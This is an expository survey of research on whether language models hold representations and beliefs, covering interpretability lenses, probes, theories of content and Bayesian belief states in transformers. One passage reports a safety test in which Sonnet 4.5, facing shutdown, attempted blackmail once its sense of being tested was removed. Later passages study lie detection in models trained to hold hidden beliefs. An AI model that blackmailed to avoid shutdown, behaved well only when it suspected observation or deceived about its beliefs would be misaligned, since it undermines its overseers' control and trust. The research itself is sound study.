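Many directions can correlate with spiders, so it matters whether the ones the lens finds are special. Gurnee and colleagues built a second vector for each intermediate step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step in different ways. They split each of these vectors into a part that a sum of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance.

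Swapping the lens part alone gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original value, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect apparently came from later layers using it to rebuild the lens part.

In the middle layers, the lens directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what random directions would explain. This is a problem for any method that judges features by reconstruction error, because an autoencoder could score well by rebuilding the other 90% accurately while describing the model's intermediate reasoning badly.

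The study also found evidence in favour of autoencoders. The researchers measured how strongly the next block of the network amplified different directions. In the middle layers, it amplified lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. They then sorted autoencoder features by how sharply each pointed to a few particular words. The network amplified the most sharply pointed features strongly, in some layers more than the lens directions. Autoencoders are trained without regard to what later layers do, so this is independent evidence that some of their features match directions with a special role in the network. The network amplified the bottom half of the features about as much as random directions. Those features may still matter to a few specialised units, but the measurement did not show this.

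### The same information in two places

The most interesting experiments for the theory of representation show what the lens directions do not affect. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks.

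Under Baker and colleagues' three levels, the "Spanish" direction reaches Level 3 (use) when the model answers questions about the language, but not when it continues the text. Whether a network uses a state may therefore depend on the task, so a claim about use should specify the task.

A second experiment looked at how Claude tracks the length of a line of text, which it has to do to break lines in the right place. The lens showed almost no numbers while Claude was doing this, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was. Changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. The model seems to hold the same information in two separate representations, one for breaking lines and one for answering questions. A probe for line length could succeed by reading either one, and its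 accuracy would not show which it had read.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results to global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The evidence that the directions matter for reasoning does not depend on this comparison. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across many layers, except those for words the model was about to produce, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, hardly changed.

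The lens can also reveal a state that affects behaviour without appearing in the answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. It still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so suspecting a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

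### What the lens leaves out

The lens still partly imposes a description, because its labels are limited to single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail", for example, shows up as the fragment "black". The researchers tried to fix this by learning directions for about 12,700 common words from passages in which each word would come next. This handled longer words much better, but someone had to supply the list of words, which brings back part of the problem with probes. Some readings from the original lens also make no sense to anyone, and the researchers do not know whether these are noise or properties without a short name.

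The directions also do not each correspond to a separate idea. About 25 are typically active at once, but after reading only the word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the listed words were active at any point. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the active directions may together form a single state of mind rather than dozens of independent contents. A list of active words also omits how the words relate to each other, so "dog", "bites" and "man" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog.

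Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the same commentary that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and he thinks it makes sense for them to use a consistent direction for each concept that many parts of the network need. But he regards the lens as an imperfect approximation of that memory and expects it to produce many false positives. He has no strong view on the comparison with a global workspace.

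The swaps are good evidence for representation in the sense of a state that carries information and that the model uses. They are also some evidence that these states are about animals and countries rather than words. Replacing "spider" with "ant" makes the model give the number of an ant's legs, and replacing "France" makes it give the right capital, language and continent for the replacement. The method's definition of the "spider" direction leaves open whether it is about the word or the animal, because it defines the direction only by its tendency to make the model produce a word. The swaps don't establish that the states can be wrong. After the "ant" swap, the model's answer of 6 is wrong because spiders have eight legs, but its internal state is mistaken only if something makes it a state about the animal in the question, and not just a state that leads to a different answer.

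## What would make a network state about something, and able to be wrong about it

Probes and interventions can show that a state such as Claude's "spider" direction carries information and that the model uses it, but they can't show what would make the state wrong. Philosophers faced the same problem with animals long before language models existed.

### The frog and the bee

Millière and Buckner say that naturalistic theories of representation mostly share two conditions. A state must reliably carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Neither condition explains how a state could be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly goes past and occasionally when a bee does. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees, so it was right about the bee. The frog's behaviour doesn't show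 that the state was wrong either, because the frog snaps at both.

The usual solution is that a state is about what it has the function of detecting, and that its function depends on its history. Frogs snap at small dark things because, over many generations, the things they caught this way tended to be flies, which fed them. Catching the occasional bee did not help preserve the habit. The state that makes a frog snap therefore has the function of detecting flies, and it is wrong when a bee sets it off. In a network, training takes the place of evolution. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, so a state's function is whatever it did that helped reduce error.

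This narrows down the content but doesn't always settle it. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains the frog's habit by the fact that the dark things were flies "or nutritious objects", but a poisonous fly is not a nutritious object. Theorists also disagree about whether the frog's response to the bee is an error, since nothing inside the frog has gone wrong. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that followers of Karen Neander usually deny that a state misrepresents when the only problem is in the surroundings. The same dispute would arise over a network that works as it did in training but receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

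Buckner has proposed a theory that looks at how a state would change through learning, rather than at its history. A state is about whatever the system's own error correction tends to make it a better indicator of. If a frog learns to leave bees alone after being stung, its state was about something other than flies-or-bees even before it learned. The theory is harder to apply to a language model once training has stopped, because nothing corrects its states any more.

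### Three criteria and a test for each

According to Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could at least in principle misrepresent the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks that many theories share, not as a strict definition. Her main contribution is a test for each criterion.

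For information, the test is a probe that succeeds on new inputs. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about a property Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected loss, measured in bits, is never lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about Z. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

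To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same output. The network uses the information if its own output then gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information about grammatical number should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the network switched to "was", the change must have disturbed something else, such as tense.

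Nobody knows how the later layers read an activation, so Harding treats each probe as a stand-in for one way they might read it. The change should therefore affect every plausible probe. She provisionally suggests counting only those successful probes that are linear and no larger than necessary.

The test for misrepresentation starts with a case the network gets wrong. The researcher shifts the activation until the probes' outputs move towards the correct label, again leaving other properties alone. If the network's output improves as expected, the original activation misrepresented the property. In one of her invented examples, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should raise the probability that BERT assigns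 to "grammatical".

An activation can also fail to represent a property without misrepresenting it. If the probes were split evenly between noun and verb, the activation would carry no information about this word's part of speech. It would misrepresent the word only if the probes pointed firmly to "verb".

The requirement to leave everything else unchanged is the hardest to meet, because no one can train a probe for every property. Harding recommends random changes of equal size as a baseline. If two properties are so entangled that no change affects one without the other, she thinks it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

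### A wrong verb and a wrong number

Millière and Buckner work through a similar test for subject–verb agreement. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", but the singular noun "cabinet" comes just before the verb and may lead the network to produce "is". When that happens, the researcher checks whether a probe for the subject's number reads "singular". If it does, she shifts the activation towards "plural" and sees whether the verb becomes "are". Positive results at both steps would be some evidence that the network misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the wrong verb. They present the procedure as an illustration and report no results from it.

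Both steps are necessary. Suppose a network makes 100 agreement errors, and the probe's reading is wrong in 80 of them. Correcting those readings repairs 70 verbs, and those 70 errors are good candidates for misrepresentation. In the other 20, the reading is right, so the error must have a different cause, perhaps a later layer that copies the number of the nearest noun. Yet pushing the activations further towards the right number might repair many of those verbs too, by outweighing the later layer. A repaired verb is therefore weak evidence of misrepresentation unless the reading was wrong to begin with. The researcher also needs to know how often the reading is wrong when the verb is right. If that were also 80%, the wrong readings would be unrelated to the errors.

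Even a perfect result would have two interpretations. The state might be about the number of the subject and wrong, or about the number of the nearest noun and right, because "cabinet" is singular. A probe trained on short sentences, where the nearest noun usually is the subject, could not distinguish these interpretations, and shifting the activation would repair the verb either way. The frog example has the same ambiguity. Training favours the subject interpretation, because verbs in English text mostly agree with their subjects, so following the wrong noun would have increased the network's error.

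Applying the test therefore requires a theory of content. Millière and Buckner accept this, citing David Chalmers's point that a good theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but that the possibility of misrepresentation doesn't determine what the content is.

### Content about text and content about the world

Whether a subject is singular or plural is a fact about a sentence. A network trained on text might have many states about grammar and none about spiders or Poland. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller think its replies about coconuts could be sensible even though it has no way of representing a coconut.

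One response is that text connects a model to the world indirectly, since people write "coconut" partly because there are coconuts. Williams is unsure that the connection is close enough, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. Even a close connection would satisfy only the information condition. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin (2021) for a further doubt about whether learning to predict the next token could give a state the function of tracking anything outside language. If training rewards a state only for helping to predict words, its function seems to be predicting words.

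Williams asks what would happen if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A language model would still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This would be a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people write, even though nothing inside the model differs between the two descriptions.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later stages of training can give a model the second kind of task. After a model learns to predict text, developers commonly train it further on human preferences between pairs of answers. If the raters prefer accurate answers, some internal states survive because they help the model to say true things. Williams reaches a similar conclusion. On this view, whether a model represents the world depends on its history of selection, so a camera or a robot body is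 neither necessary nor sufficient, as Millière and Buckner point out. Mollo and Millière also suggest, more speculatively, that training on a board game alone could be enough under some conditions, which Othello-GPT might meet.

But raters can only reward what they believe to be true. A rater who had missed the news about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw" too, so one could say that the model's states have the function of tracking what raters accept. Mollo and Millière could reply that raters mostly believe Warsaw is the capital because it is. That seems correct, but most people who write that Warsaw is the capital do so for the same reason. If the link through raters is good enough, it is less obvious that the link through ordinary text is inadequate. Williams probably gives the best answer, which is that predictive training never penalises a false continuation for being false, whereas raters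 often do. The two kinds of training then differ in degree.

Preference training also begins with a model that can already name capitals, and it may barely change the relevant states. Those states would then come to be about Poland with hardly any change in the states themselves. Williams can accept this odd result because, on the account he adopts, a process can give a disposition its function by reinforcing it as well as by creating it.

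### Maps that the network has to use

Williams mainly asks whether a structural correspondence can give a state its content. Two structures correspond if their parts can be paired so that relations in the first preserve the pattern of relations in the second. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, the place cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the connections among the cells match the layout of the places. In language models, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours produce similar activations, though the match was modest.

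Correspondences like these are too common to be enough for representation. Distances among the states of a frog's neurons might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions.

The first condition is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing has to respond to the internal relation. He borrows an example from Nicholas Shea, in which neurons differ slightly in colour and their hues happen to correspond to something in the environment. The hues represent nothing, since no process in the brain responds to them. The second condition is success relevance. How well the system does its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one, which rules out the asteroids.

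The best evidence Williams finds for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They found that when some models give the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector to an activation that would otherwise lead to "Poland". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model may work out the step from "France" to "Paris" in a worked example and then take the same step from "Poland". If France were at (1, 0), Paris at (1, 2) and Poland at (4, 0), the step would be (0, 2) and would lead to (4, 2), where Warsaw should be. A model that did this would be sensitive to a relation between activations, not only to each activation separately.

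Success relevance is harder to establish because the structure of the world resembles the structure of what people write about it. The colour result might depend only on which words tend to accompany "turquoise" and "navy". Williams suggests looking at cases where the two structures differ. Writers probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a layer to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare how much each change helps.

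What counts as helping depends on the model's training. A model trained only to predict text should be scored on how probable its answers are, while a model trained on human ratings should be scored on whether its answers are true. Even a purely predictive model might use the real structure. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then distort them.

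Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of this experiment. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from models' activations, then shifted the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them towards helped slightly. But they scored purely predictive models by whether their answers were geographically true, and did not compare the real map with the statistics of words. The second problem is more serious, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map.

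### Looking for truth inside a model

A state that tracked whether statements are true would be especially valuable, because researchers could detect lies by comparing it with the model's output. It is also especially hard to identify, because a probe may instead detect another property that the true examples share.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on 6,084 simple statements about six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested them on subjects left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the language model LLaMA 30b. Probes trained without the statements about scientific facts classified 81% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

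Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. A probe that ignored negation would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, so if it was right about 82% of the facts, it would be right about only 18% of their negations. The actual scores lie between 18% and 50%, which suggests that the probes were somewhat sensitive to negation but relied mostly on something else.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which now included the unnegated version of every test statement, correctly labelled. The probes' accuracy on the negated facts still rose only to between 53% and 60%. In the reverse experiment, with negated facts in the training data and negated company statements in the test, accuracy was 57% to 63%.

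These results show that the probes had not found a representation of truth, but LLaMA may still have had one. Levinstein and Herrmann reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs. They think that systems will often track the truth because it helps them achieve other goals, and that whether a given model does so is therefore largely an empirical question.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state a belief. Millière and Buckner summarise them as follows:

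- Accuracy: the state tracks the truth.
- Coherence: it is logically and semantically consistent.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model employs it to guide its output.

Negation is a simple test of coherence. If a probe reads credences that obey the rules of probability, its outputs for a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.8 to "the earth orbits the sun" and 0.7 to the negation fails this test, because the two outputs add up to 1.5.

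A belief probe should be judged against what the model believes, which may be false. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, the probe should label that misconception "true". Yet researchers typically train probes on labels based on what is actually true, so this output counts as an error in training. If a probe were right even where the model was misinformed, that would be good evidence that it was detecting something other than the model's beliefs.

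Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used linear probes to test several models against the four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use, and training the probes on varied statements produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. This is the most favourable of the recent results, although it is weakest on coherence, which the negation tests had already shown to be a problem.

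Some of the difficulty may come from forcing every statement into one of two classes. A probe with only the classes "true" and "false" must assign one of them even to a statement about an invented town, about which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes.

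Lies provide a more severe test because they separate a model's statements from any beliefs it may have. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated four lie detectors in two settings. In one, prompts gave 31 models a wide range of motives for lying, and all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The other used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Such a model might have learned only to give wrong answers, without holding a contrary belief, so Cooney confirmed the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to new tasks.

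Both activation probes did much worse on these trained models, as did a detector based on output probabilities. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection had favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. One possible explanation for the probes' worse results is that a prompt to lie leaves its own traces in the activations, which a probe can detect without detecting any conflict with a belief.

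Good lie detection may not require access to an internal belief. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked models whether their own statements were truthful. This method scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their best method averaged 0.88. The models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently, so asking might work less well on a model that had learned to do both.

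### Representations without beliefs, and beliefs without probes

According to Millière and Buckner, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein separate representation from belief. They hold that work on the internals of language models gives strong reasons to think the models have robust representations, but that it is debatable whether these amount to beliefs. In folk psychology, beliefs combine with desires to produce actions and remain fairly stable over time. A language model may answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, which is hard to reconcile with a stable belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* separates the two less sharply, and lists both a state's information and its connection to action among the features a belief must have.

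Sceptics think the question is confused because a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. They think people who say otherwise are treating it as human, though some sceptics allow that it can be useful to pretend it has beliefs. If their only reason for denying that it has beliefs is that developers trained it to predict tokens, their argument is weak. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, since a system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does.

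Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend a strong version of this view, arguing that people constantly and literally say that chatbots answer questions. Answering a question involves beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers also justifies attributing those beliefs and intentions to it. On this view, the results on truth probes would hardly matter to whether a chatbot has beliefs.

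This makes beliefs easy to find, perhaps too easy. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, points out that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent. Interpreting behaviour therefore requires a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances, and he admits that people don't meet such standards either. The two boat passengers presented a similar problem, because their different priors and costs led to the same answers.

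Credences raise extra difficulties. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2025) argue that none of the three main ways of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. A model's reported confidence is generated text, which varies at random. Asking repeatedly and counting the answers gives results that depend on settings the user controls. The probabilities a model gives to the next token are not probabilities that a claim is true. Asked for the capital of Poland, a model might give 0.6 to "Warsaw" and 0.3 to "The", as the start of "The capital is Warsaw", but neither number is its credence that Warsaw is the capital.

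### Whether the labels are a gloss

Egan's view that content is a gloss extends easily to networks. The directions that probes find exist, and interventions show that some of them affect the output. On this view, labels such as "plural" or "Poland" would just help researchers keep track of what the network is doing.

The tests for misrepresentation partly encourage this view, because the researcher supplies the correct label. Harding also stipulates the task and a measure of good performance, instead of deriving the task from the network's history, so her notion of representation is relative to the chosen task. She does this to avoid settling what grounds content, and argues that we need to know how to find and manipulate representations whatever the answer is. She leaves open an error theory, on which any impression that models represent language is misleading and their behaviour has no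 explanation at that level.

The gloss theorist can draw a further argument from theories that base content on history. Imagine two networks with identical weights, one produced by training and the other by a random number generator. They would respond identically to every probe and intervention. If content depends on history, only the trained network has states about anything, so content seems to make no difference to what either network does next. A defender can reply that content explains why the trained network has states that make it successful, whereas the other network has them by luck. But the gloss theorist can give the same explanation by citing the training history, without calling any of it content.

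The strongest evidence against the gloss view could come from comparing rival labels. If a label is merely convenient, there is no particular reason to expect it to predict the results of experiments that nobody had in mind when choosing it. "Number of the subject" and "number of the nearest noun" lead to different predictions about long sentences and about which pronoun the network will use later, as "capital" and "most often mentioned city" do about Australia. If one label kept predicting better than the others in new tasks and under new interventions, the choice between them would not be up to the researcher. If several kept predicting equally well, that would favour the gloss view.

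Further training could provide another test, based on Buckner's theory. A researcher could train the network on sentences where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, and see which of the two the state comes to track more closely. The result would not depend on her labels, because the loss function drives the change, not the probe. But it would still depend on the task she set, and the gloss theorist could say that she had given the state a new role instead of revealing its old one. The experiment would be more convincing the more closely the extra training resembled the original training.

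These experiments could show that a label is not arbitrary, which would refute a crude version of the gloss view but not a more careful one. Defenders of the careful version could describe a wrong reading of "The keys to the cabinet" as a case where a state that normally occurs with singular subjects occurs with a plural one. They would identify the same cases and predict the same wrong verbs without saying that the network has made a mistake about anything.

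## Testing for Bayesian belief states inside transformers

Choosing what to probe for is easier if a researcher generates the training data from a known random process. She can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate which credences the evidence supports after each symbol, and check whether the network's activations contain them. Researchers have done this mostly with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

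### A source with two hidden states

A simple example of a hidden Markov model is a program that is always in one of two states, A or B, which an observer can't see. At each step it emits a 0 or a 1. The probability of a 0 is 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. The program then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other.

Suppose an observer knows all this, starts with a credence of 0.5 in each state, and sees a 0. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B, so her credence in A rises to 0.40/0.55, or 0.727. The program may switch states before the next symbol, so her credence that it will then be in A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The probability of another 0 is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

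Her belief state at any point is her credences in A and B. A second 0 would raise her credence in A for the following step to 0.781, while a 1 would lower it to 0.404. The order of the symbols also matters, because the latest symbol is the best evidence about the current state. A 1 followed by a 0 gives 0.505 rather than 0.404.

A network trained to predict this program's output receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. When the true probability of a 0 is 0.641, the average penalty is 0.942 bits if the network gives 0.641, 1 bit if it gives 0.5, and 1.040 bits if it gives 0.8. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) set out the general result in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. Whatever the network's architecture, the predictions with the lowest average penalty are those of a Bayesian whose prior matches how the data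 arise.

A network that predicts well must therefore have nearly Bayesian outputs. But a look-up table with one entry for each of the 2,046 possible sequences of up to ten symbols could produce the same outputs. As with Wald's theorem about decision rules, Bayesian outputs alone are not evidence of internal credal states.

### Finding belief states in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, examined the network's internal activations. One of their data sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state about Mess3 is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different hidden state. The belief states that actual sequences produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, so a close match in the activations is unlikely to be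 an accident.

Researchers trained a transformer to predict Mess3's next symbol and recorded 64 activations from its last layer for every input sequence. They then used linear regression to fit a probe that estimates all three credences from those activations. The estimates reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical distance of roughly 0.02 from the correct point.

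They also fitted the probe to earlier versions of the same network, which had less training. The fractal emerged gradually and the error fell as training went on, so the structure of the input and the architecture cannot by themselves explain the final fit. The final fit also remained good when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

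However, anyone who knows how Mess3 works can calculate the belief state from the correct next-symbol probabilities. The same is true of the program with two states, where the probability of a 0 is always 0.3 plus half the credence in A. The output of a network that predicts such a source well therefore already gives the belief state, in effect. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this kind of representation is not "emergent".

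Another of the sources avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose one observer knows that the first bit of a trio was 0 and another knows that it was 1. Both assign a probability of 0.5 to each value of the second bit, but their belief states differ, and after seeing the same second bit they will predict opposite values for the third.

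This source has 36 distinct belief states. A linear map could not recover them all from any single layer of the trained network, but it could from the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with a score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with a score of only 0.31. The network therefore keeps distinctions that make no difference to its next output.

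It is less clear that a network has to do this. Shai and colleagues argue that a network which dropped these distinctions would make worse predictions later. But a transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so it doesn't have to carry everything forward, and they accept that the theory's implications are less obvious for transformers than for networks that keep a running state. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without linearly readable belief states. The linear arrangement is therefore a finding about what training tends to produce, since good prediction doesn't require it.

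Some researchers use "belief state" in a weaker sense. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as any function of the history that preserves everything relevant to predicting the future. A list of all the symbols seen so far meets this definition, even though it doesn't assign a credence to anything.

### How attention adds up the evidence

An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, using each posterior to form the next prior. A transformer instead processes all positions in a sequence in parallel, and its attention combines information by adding up contributions from earlier symbols, with weights that can't be negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how small transformers trained on versions of Mess3 work within these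 constraints.

They found that attention treats each symbol as a separate piece of evidence. It starts from the credences that would be right without any evidence and adds a correction for each symbol, with smaller corrections for older symbols. In the program with two states, the starting credence in A is 0.5. If the latest symbol is a 0, it adds 0.182, and a 0 one step earlier adds 0.8 times as much, or 0.145. After two 0s the total is 0.827, fairly close to the correct 0.781. After four 0s the total is 1.037, which is impossible for a credence, and the correct figure is 0.841.

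The sums therefore need correcting, and in the trained networks the component after attention, which works on each position separately, turns them into nearly the right belief states. Piotrowski and colleagues saw an unfamiliar fractal after attention and the Bayesian pattern at the end.

The factor of 0.8 is the source's probability of staying in a state minus its probability of switching. Piotrowski and colleagues calculated the equivalent factor for Mess3 and found that attention weights shrank with distance at that rate. Their theory also predicts that a single attention head (one unit of attention) can't fully track belief states if the source switches state more often than it stays. The factor is then negative, so the same symbol counts in favour of a state at one distance and against it at the next. One head can't reproduce this alternation because its weights can't be negative, but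 two heads can. Networks with one head learned incomplete belief states and made worse predictions, and adding a second head solved the problem. This is better evidence for the theory than a good fit, because the theory specifies in advance which networks should fail.

It also complicates realism about Bayesian models. Rescorla's realism requires approximately Bayesian transitions between credal states. In a one-layer transformer, the belief state at each position is a nearly correct posterior, but it has no effect on the belief state at the next position, because attention takes only the original symbols as input. A realist could reply that each posterior still results from combining a fixed prior with all the evidence so far in a single step. That reply seems fair, although it gives up the idea of a mind that revises its beliefs as evidence arrives.

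### Changing the belief state

Shai and colleagues say that they did not test whether the network uses its belief states for Bayesian updating. An intervention can test part of this, because Bayes' theorem gives the exact result to expect. If a researcher raises the credence in A from 0.682 to 1, the network's predicted probability of a 0 should rise from 0.641 to 0.8. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) stresses that the timing has to be right. If the researcher instead sets to 1 the credence that the program was in A one step earlier, the correct probability is 0.75, because the program might have switched since then.

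Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran this kind of test on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They first fitted a probe by ordinary regression, as the original study had. The probe recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but shifting the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the network's predictions. They then fitted probes with a penalty on large weights and chose the penalty strength that worked best in interventions. Shifting the activations along the best probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' theorem requires. The mean squared difference between the actual and required predictions was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe.

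An accurate probe can be useless for steering. Suppose that one direction in activation space has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the credence, while another, uncorrelated with the first, has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression divides covariance by variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 10. The smallest change that alters the probe's reading then lies almost entirely along the low-variance direction, which the network may not use. A penalty on the weights in effect adds a constant to each variance. If the constant is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and testing the probe on new sequences did not reveal the problem.

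The penalised probe supports the claim that the network's predictions depend on something like a belief state. But its picture of the triangle was visibly distorted, and its reading error was about 40 times the ordinary probe's. This may be because, so close to the output, the directions that affect predictions mainly carry scores for the three symbols, and probabilities are a nonlinear function of those scores. If so, the ordinary probe's near-perfect fractal depends partly on activity that doesn't affect the output. The intervention also cannot distinguish a credence about Mess3's hidden state from a prediction about its next symbol, because each determines the other. A test on the source with the matching bits would be more informative, because changing the credence about the first bit should change a later prediction but not the next one.

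In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used one intervention to test two predictions. Their data consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol shows whether a "parent" variable is plus or minus, and the other two do the same for its "children". Each child matches the parent with a probability that depends on the context the group comes from.

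Suppose this probability is 0.8 and the network has seen one child, which was plus. The next symbol should be plus with probability 0.8 if it is the parent and 0.68 if it is the unseen child. If an intervention then adds as much evidence as another plus child would, these probabilities should rise to 0.941 and 0.765. We would not expect them to move together in this way if the network stored the two predictions separately.

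Mohammadpour and Franke tried this on 45 networks, each with only 4,051 parameters. The intervention moved the parent's probability by slightly less than it should have, and the child's probability moved with it by about as much as Bayes' theorem requires. This is good evidence that both predictions use the same internal state. The state is cruder than a credence, because immediately after attention it encodes only whether the evidence favours plus, minus or neither. A later step rescales the activations, which strengthens the state's effect when the network has seen two children that agree. The strength of the credence therefore depends on how many children the network has seen, and is not part of the state that the intervention changed.

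### New sources and new combinations

Changing a network's source of data is the equivalent of the experiments that alter people's priors. If the program with two states stayed in its state with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the credence in A after a single 0 should fall from 0.682 to 0.545.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences that each came from a new source with five hidden states. Each sequence began with an encoding of its source's probabilities. At the training length of 20 symbols, the uncertainty in the transformer's output differed from the correct uncertainty by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. A network of the same size without attention was wrong by about 0.4 bits at every length. Renumbering the hidden states did not change the transformer's accuracy.

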